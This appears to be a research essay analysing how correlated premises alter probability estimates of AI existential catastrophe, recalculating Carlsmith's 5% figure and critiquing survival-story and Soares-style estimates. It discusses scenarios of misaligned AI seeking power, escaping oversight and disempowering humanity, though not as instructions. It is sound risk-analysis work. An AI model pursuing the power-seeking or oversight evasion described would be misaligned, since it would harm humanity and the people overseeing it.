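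There is some reason to think worlds with rapid AI progress are hard to imagine. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups for similar conditional forecasts. Economists' overall forecasts for the American economy were fairly close together and near historical trends, but the range of plausible outcomes widened when they assumed rapid AI progress. Their agreement about the most likely future didn't reflect how unsure they were about a more extreme one.

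Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do, and less from how soon they expected it to arrive. If the same is true of catastrophe, two forecasters could agree that progress will be rapid and still give very different probabilities to every later premise.

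## Which way and how far the estimate moves

If the premises are dependent, how much to change Carlsmith's 5% estimate depends on how much more likely each premise is in dangerous worlds, and on whether his figures already allow for this.

### Recalculating Carlsmith's 5%

Suppose Carlsmith used the same mix of ordinary and dangerous worlds for every premise on his list, so that each of his figures is an average over both kinds of world in their original proportions. Suppose also that a quarter of worlds are dangerous, and that in those worlds Alignment Difficulty has an 80% chance of being true, Power-Seeking 90% and Disempowerment 80%. To keep the averages at his 40%, 65% and 40%, the chances in ordinary worlds must be about 27%, 57% and 27%.

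If the premises are independent within each group, the chance that these three are all true is

0.25 × (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8) + 0.75 × (0.267 × 0.567 × 0.267) = 0.144 + 0.030 = 0.174

Multiplying the averages gives only 0.104. The other three premises have the same chance in every world and contribute a factor of 0.494 (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.95). The total therefore rises from 5.1% to 8.6%, and dangerous worlds account for 83% of the new total.

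Caution can reverse the result. Suppose people in dangerous worlds react so strongly to a trillion-dollar disaster that Disempowerment has only a 20% chance there. If its average chance is still 40%, the total is 4.4%, slightly below Carlsmith's figure. The two effects cancel when the chance of Disempowerment in dangerous worlds is about 31%. So whether the correction raises or lowers the estimate depends on how often people in dangerous worlds would regain control, and the incidents of 2026 are weak evidence about that.

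Keeping the average at 40% also requires Disempowerment to be more likely in ordinary worlds (47%) than in dangerous ones, which is odd. Leaving Disempowerment at 27% in ordinary worlds instead would lower the average to 25% and the total to 3.3%. But multiplying the averages would then give 3.2%, so almost all of that fall comes from the lower average rather than from dependence.

The table shows how the total changes with other assumptions. Carlsmith's averages stay the same in every row.

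| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Every premise has the same chance in all worlds | 5.1% |
| Three middle premises at 80%, 90% and 80% in dangerous worlds | 8.6% |
| The same, but only 10% of worlds are dangerous | 6.3% |
| The same, but 40% of worlds are dangerous | 11.6% |
| A quarter dangerous, with Disempowerment at 20% there | 4.4% |
| A quarter dangerous, with Possibility at 90% and Incentives at 95% there too | 12.9% |
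| Nothing known about dependence | 0% to 40% |

Direct coupling would add some uncertainty to the 8.6% estimate. If the three middle premises could depend on one another in any way within dangerous worlds, the total would be between 7.7% and 11.4%.

The last row comes from the Fréchet bounds. The upper limit is 40%, the probability assigned to Alignment Difficulty and also to Disempowerment. If a forecaster is confident that Possibility, Incentives and Catastrophe are independent of the rest, the upper limit falls to 20%.

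### Why the correction is so much smaller than 158-fold

In the 5% example, dependence made catastrophe 158 times as likely as the estimate from multiplying the premises' average chances. Here it makes catastrophe 1.7 times as likely. The difference comes from how much dangerous worlds contribute. To calculate that contribution as a multiple of the original estimate, we divide each premise's chance in dangerous worlds by its average chance, multiply those ratios together, and then multiply by the share of worlds that are dangerous.

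- In the 5% example, each of the six premises was 3.8 times as likely in dangerous worlds as on average, which gives 0.05 × 3.83⁶, or about 158.
- In the recalculation, the three ratios are 2, 1.4 and 2, which gives 0.25 × 5.5, or about 1.4. Ordinary worlds add another 0.3.

Fewer premises vary between the two kinds of world, and the probability of each has less room to rise. Because no probability can exceed 100%, a premise with an average probability of 40% can be at most 2.5 times as likely in dangerous worlds as it is on average. For a premise with an average of 65%, the limit is about 1.5 times.

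The Fréchet bounds limit how far dependence can raise the estimate. With Carlsmith's averages, the true figure can't be more than 7.8 times the product (40% ÷ 5.1%), however the premises depend on one another. In the 5% example, the limit was about 1,400 times. So a critic who says dependence makes Carlsmith's estimate a hundred times too low must also reject some of his individual numbers.

The correction is also small compared with disagreements about the inputs. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report have a median of 9.15%, and a distribution fitted to them puts about a tenth of experts above 17%. Switching to a different reviewer's estimates could easily change the answer by more than the correction from 5.1% to 8.6%.

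### Correcting the same number twice

The estimate needs no correction if Carlsmith's figures are conditional, as he labelled them. Anyone who prefers 8.6% has to argue that his figures are closer to simple averages.

In the exercise, the chance that the world is dangerous rises from 25% to 50% if Alignment Difficulty is true, and to 61% if Power-Seeking is true as well. The correct conditional probability is therefore 40% for Alignment Difficulty, the same as Carlsmith published, but 73% rather than 65% for Power-Seeking and 59% rather than 40% for Disempowerment. Most of the disagreement is thus about Disempowerment. A critic who defends the higher figures has to explain why, after AI systems that are hard to align have caused a trillion dollars of damage, humanity is more likely than not to lose power permanently.

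Carlsmith has shown some sympathy for this view. Soares argued that few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so a disaster that large would rarely stop short of killing everyone. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking about revising the Disempowerment figure to reflect a greater correlation between the two outcomes. Changing that figure alone to 59% would raise the total to 7.6%.

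Multiplying his later estimate of more than 10% by 1.7 could easily count dependence twice, because the increase from 5% may already partly account for it. A forecaster can make the same mistake by applying separate corrections for hard alignment, fast progress and racing. Those conditions overlap, so each later premise needs a single probability that takes all three into account.

Carlsmith suggested avoiding the problem by making the underlying factor a separate premise. If Trump's skill as a campaigner explains why he kept passing stages, the forecaster should estimate directly how likely he is to be a good campaigner, and also allow for the chance that he wins without being one. For AI, Carlsmith's main candidates for such a factor were a fast or concentrated rise in capabilities, general incompetence in society, and the possibility that pessimists such as Yudkowsky are right about most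 things. He doubted that the difficulty of alignment is strongly linked, as a fact about the world, to when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds.

He also insisted that some claims do require several unlikely things, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Multiplying small probabilities is the right way to assess that prediction, and it would be a mistake to call it a fallacy.

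Comparing a long list of premises with a short one can reveal poor conditioning, because properly conditional figures should give nearly the same total for both. Soares tested himself on all six of Carlsmith's premises and got 69%, compared with 77% for the three-premise version. Carlsmith's totals agree, at about 5% for both versions, but he deliberately made them consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that he conditioned well.

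### When everything must fail and when one failure is enough

Dependence raises the chance that several things all happen but lowers the chance that at least one does. Suppose five hazards each have a 10% chance of occurring.

| How the hazards are related | At least one occurs | All five occur |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.001% |
| Each has a 55% chance in a tenth of worlds and a 5% chance elsewhere | 30% | 0.5% |
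| They always occur together | 10% | 10% |

The average number of hazards per world is one half in every row, but dependence concentrates the hazards in fewer worlds, leaving more worlds with none. This lowers the risk of catastrophe if any one hazard would be fatal, and greatly raises it if people are safe until all five occur.

Safeguards that back one another up belong in the last column. Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If any one of the ten is enough and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as the single technique.

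Before correcting an estimate for dependence, a forecaster has to know whether the event requires all of several things to happen or at least one of them. Carlsmith's route to catastrophe requires every premise to hold, so positive dependence raises his estimate. Someone who adds up the risks from misaligned AI, engineered pandemics and war between AI-armed states is estimating the chance of at least one disaster, and a common cause would usually lower that total.

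### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the risk by asking how humanity might survive the next few thousand years. They consider four possibilities:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
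- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail. The argument therefore has the same structure as Carlsmith's, even though it focuses on survival, and dependence between the failures raises the risk. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of success gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. With a 10% chance for each story, the risk is 66%, and with 90% it is 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues think that 90% is too optimistic for every story and that the total risk is probably at least 5%.

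The paper's formula is correct because it makes each probability conditional on the failure of the earlier stories. The paper compares it to four biased coins, each tossed only if the previous one landed tails. But a forecaster who answers 50% four times is assuming that three failures are no evidence about the chance of a fourth.

If each story instead has an 80% chance of failing in half of all worlds and a 20% chance in the other half, each still fails 50% of the time overall. But all four fail in 21% of worlds, more than three times the 6.25% expected if they failed independently. With a milder split of 65% and 35%, all four fail in 9.7% of worlds.

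Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four stories as structurally independent. This is reasonable for some of the arguments, since scientific barriers have little to do with whether governments can agree on a ban. But the outcomes may still be dependent even if the arguments are not, and Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Fallible people and equipment make both alignment and oversight harder, as would a conflict between AI systems and humans.

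Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which is possible only if people can align it. Grossi divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. If alignment has failed, only the second kind remains, so the chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50% to 25% and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Adding a third kind of oversight, which relies on a ban, raises the risk to 10.4%.

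The direction of this correction is plausible, but the size isn't reliable. Grossi notes that treating unknown possibilities as equally likely is controversial, and the answer changes with the number of kinds one lists. The figures also conflict. If aligned AI always makes oversight possible, as Grossi assumes, and alignment has a 50% chance, then oversight through aligned AI must also have a 50% chance, but the calculation gives it 25%. And anyone whose 50% estimate for oversight already accounted for alignment failing doesn't need the correction.

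The stories can also affect one another directly. Grossi imagines a warning shot that leads governments to attempt a ban, after which funding for AI research dries up. If powerful AI then arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, people may understand it less well and find it harder to oversee. The failed ban would then make oversight more likely to fail, which raises the chance that all four stories fail.

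Cappelen and colleagues describe a case that works the other way, in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Successful oversight made a ban less likely here, and oversight failures that people survive would make one more likely. The two safeguards would therefore tend to fail in different worlds, so multiplying their separate failure rates would overstate the risk.

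### Survival stories nobody has thought of

Any list of survival stories may be incomplete. Dung's commentary *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* gives the example of a future with many misaligned superhuman AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. Leaving out such possibilities makes the risk look too high, so Dung treats the survival-story estimate as an upper bound. Carlsmith's method gives a lower bound, and Dung recommends using both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

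This check is useful, but both bounds require good conditional probabilities. A forecaster who gives four stories 50% each and ignores dependence might call 6.25% an upper bound when the true risk is 21%. Carlsmith's 5.1% would fail as a lower bound if caution reduced the risk on his route to 4.4% and other routes added little. The upper bound also covers a few thousand years, which allows much more time for a catastrophe than the decades to 2070 covered by the lower bound.

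In their December 2025 response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed that their method gives an upper bound in principle, and they accepted a future with many powerful AI systems as a fifth story. But they doubted that the overestimate is large. They compared their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party, where someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons for staying away.

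Grossi is less confident that forecasters know the main possibilities. Adding one unknown story with a 50% chance of success cuts the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%, and adding four cuts it to 0.39%. Since nobody knows how many unknown stories there are, Grossi concludes there is no sensible way to choose a number.

Dependence makes this problem less severe. In the example where each story has an 80% chance of failing in half of all worlds and a 20% chance in the rest, adding four more stories of the same kind lowers the risk from 21% to 8.4%. That is still a large fall, but much smaller than the 16-fold fall that Grossi's figures imply. The conditions that make the known stories fail would probably make some of the unknown ones fail too.

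Whether shared faults raise or lower the risk from multiple AI systems depends on how many systems must be misaligned to destroy humanity. Suppose there are five powerful systems, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned. If one misaligned system is enough, the risk is 41% when the systems are independent and 10% when they share the same faults. If aligned systems can restrain the others, so that all five must be misaligned, the risk is 0.001% when they are independent and still 10% when they share the same faults. Using different training methods for each system, to make their faults more independent, would therefore raise the risk in the first case and greatly reduce it in the second. Cappelen and colleagues consider both possibilities and don't claim to know which is more realistic.

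### Small risks that build up over time

*AI Survival Stories* also argues that oversight has to work every time to protect humanity for thousands of years, so a single failure is enough to end that protection. Cappelen and colleagues warn that small risks will accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated.

If the risk of destruction is 0.1% a year and the years are independent, the total risk over 3,000 years is 95%. But suppose the 0.1% reflects uncertainty about how good oversight is, with a 1% annual risk in a tenth of worlds and none in the rest. The risk in the first year is still 0.1%, but the total over 3,000 years is only 10%. Surviving the early centuries would be strong evidence of being in a safe world.

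Dependence between the four stories raises the estimated risk, while dependence between years lowers the part of that risk that comes from oversight. The reduction is large only if some worlds are almost perfectly safe for a very long time. Cappelen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such worlds are common. Developers who have made a system safe tend to build a more powerful one, and each new capability may bring a period of danger before safety methods catch up.

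### Soares and the things that must go right

Posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%. His conditions fall into three groups:

- The world has to allow a good outcome. For example, a leading organisation needs a workable plan for using advanced AI to prevent disaster, and enough time to carry it out.
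- Researchers have to solve alignment, which includes noticing every lethal problem early enough to fix it.
- The organisation that builds the AI has to tell real solutions from false ones, act on warning signs and keep its methods from leaking.

If survival requires all of these conditions, any one failure is enough for ruin. Dependence between them then makes ruin less likely, whereas it raises Carlsmith's estimate.

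Soares agrees that the conditions are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, because a society able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He therefore puts the chance of survival above the product of the chances of solving each problem. Adding more problems to the list can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence.

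Suppose humanity's survival has ten requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met. If they are independent, humanity survives in 0.1% of worlds. Now suppose that a tenth of worlds are highly competent, and that each requirement has a 95% chance of being met there and a 45% chance elsewhere. Each requirement's average chance across all worlds is still 50%, but humanity now survives in 6% of them. Dependence has made survival about 60 times as likely, but has lowered the chance of ruin only from 99.9% to 94%. Soares can therefore accept a great deal of dependence and still expect ruin, as long as he thinks competent worlds are rare.

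A stronger objection is that some of his conditions may not be necessary. He acknowledges that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination, and that humanity might avoid the problem altogether, for instance by developing digital copies of human brains first. A commenter on his post complained that it assumes, without listing this as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If people could often stop such a system, humanity could survive even if several of his conditions were not met.

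Soares's earlier comments on Carlsmith's report contain a shorter version that is easier to compare with the report's argument. In this version, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Soares gave these conditions chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, only as an illustration, and multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of meeting all three. If those figures are averages, dependence between the conditions could raise that chance to as much as 50%. Carlsmith replied that people might well survive without all three, for example if less careful researchers faced an easy enough problem.

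Carlsmith's 5% and the 22.5% for Soares's conditions don't contradict each other. Together they cover less than 28% of the probability. In the remaining worlds, at least one of Carlsmith's premises is false and at least one of Soares's conditions is missing. Carlsmith expects humanity to survive in nearly all of those worlds, while Soares expects catastrophe in most of them. Correcting both products for dependence would change the size of this remainder, but it wouldn't show whether Carlsmith or Soares is right about it.
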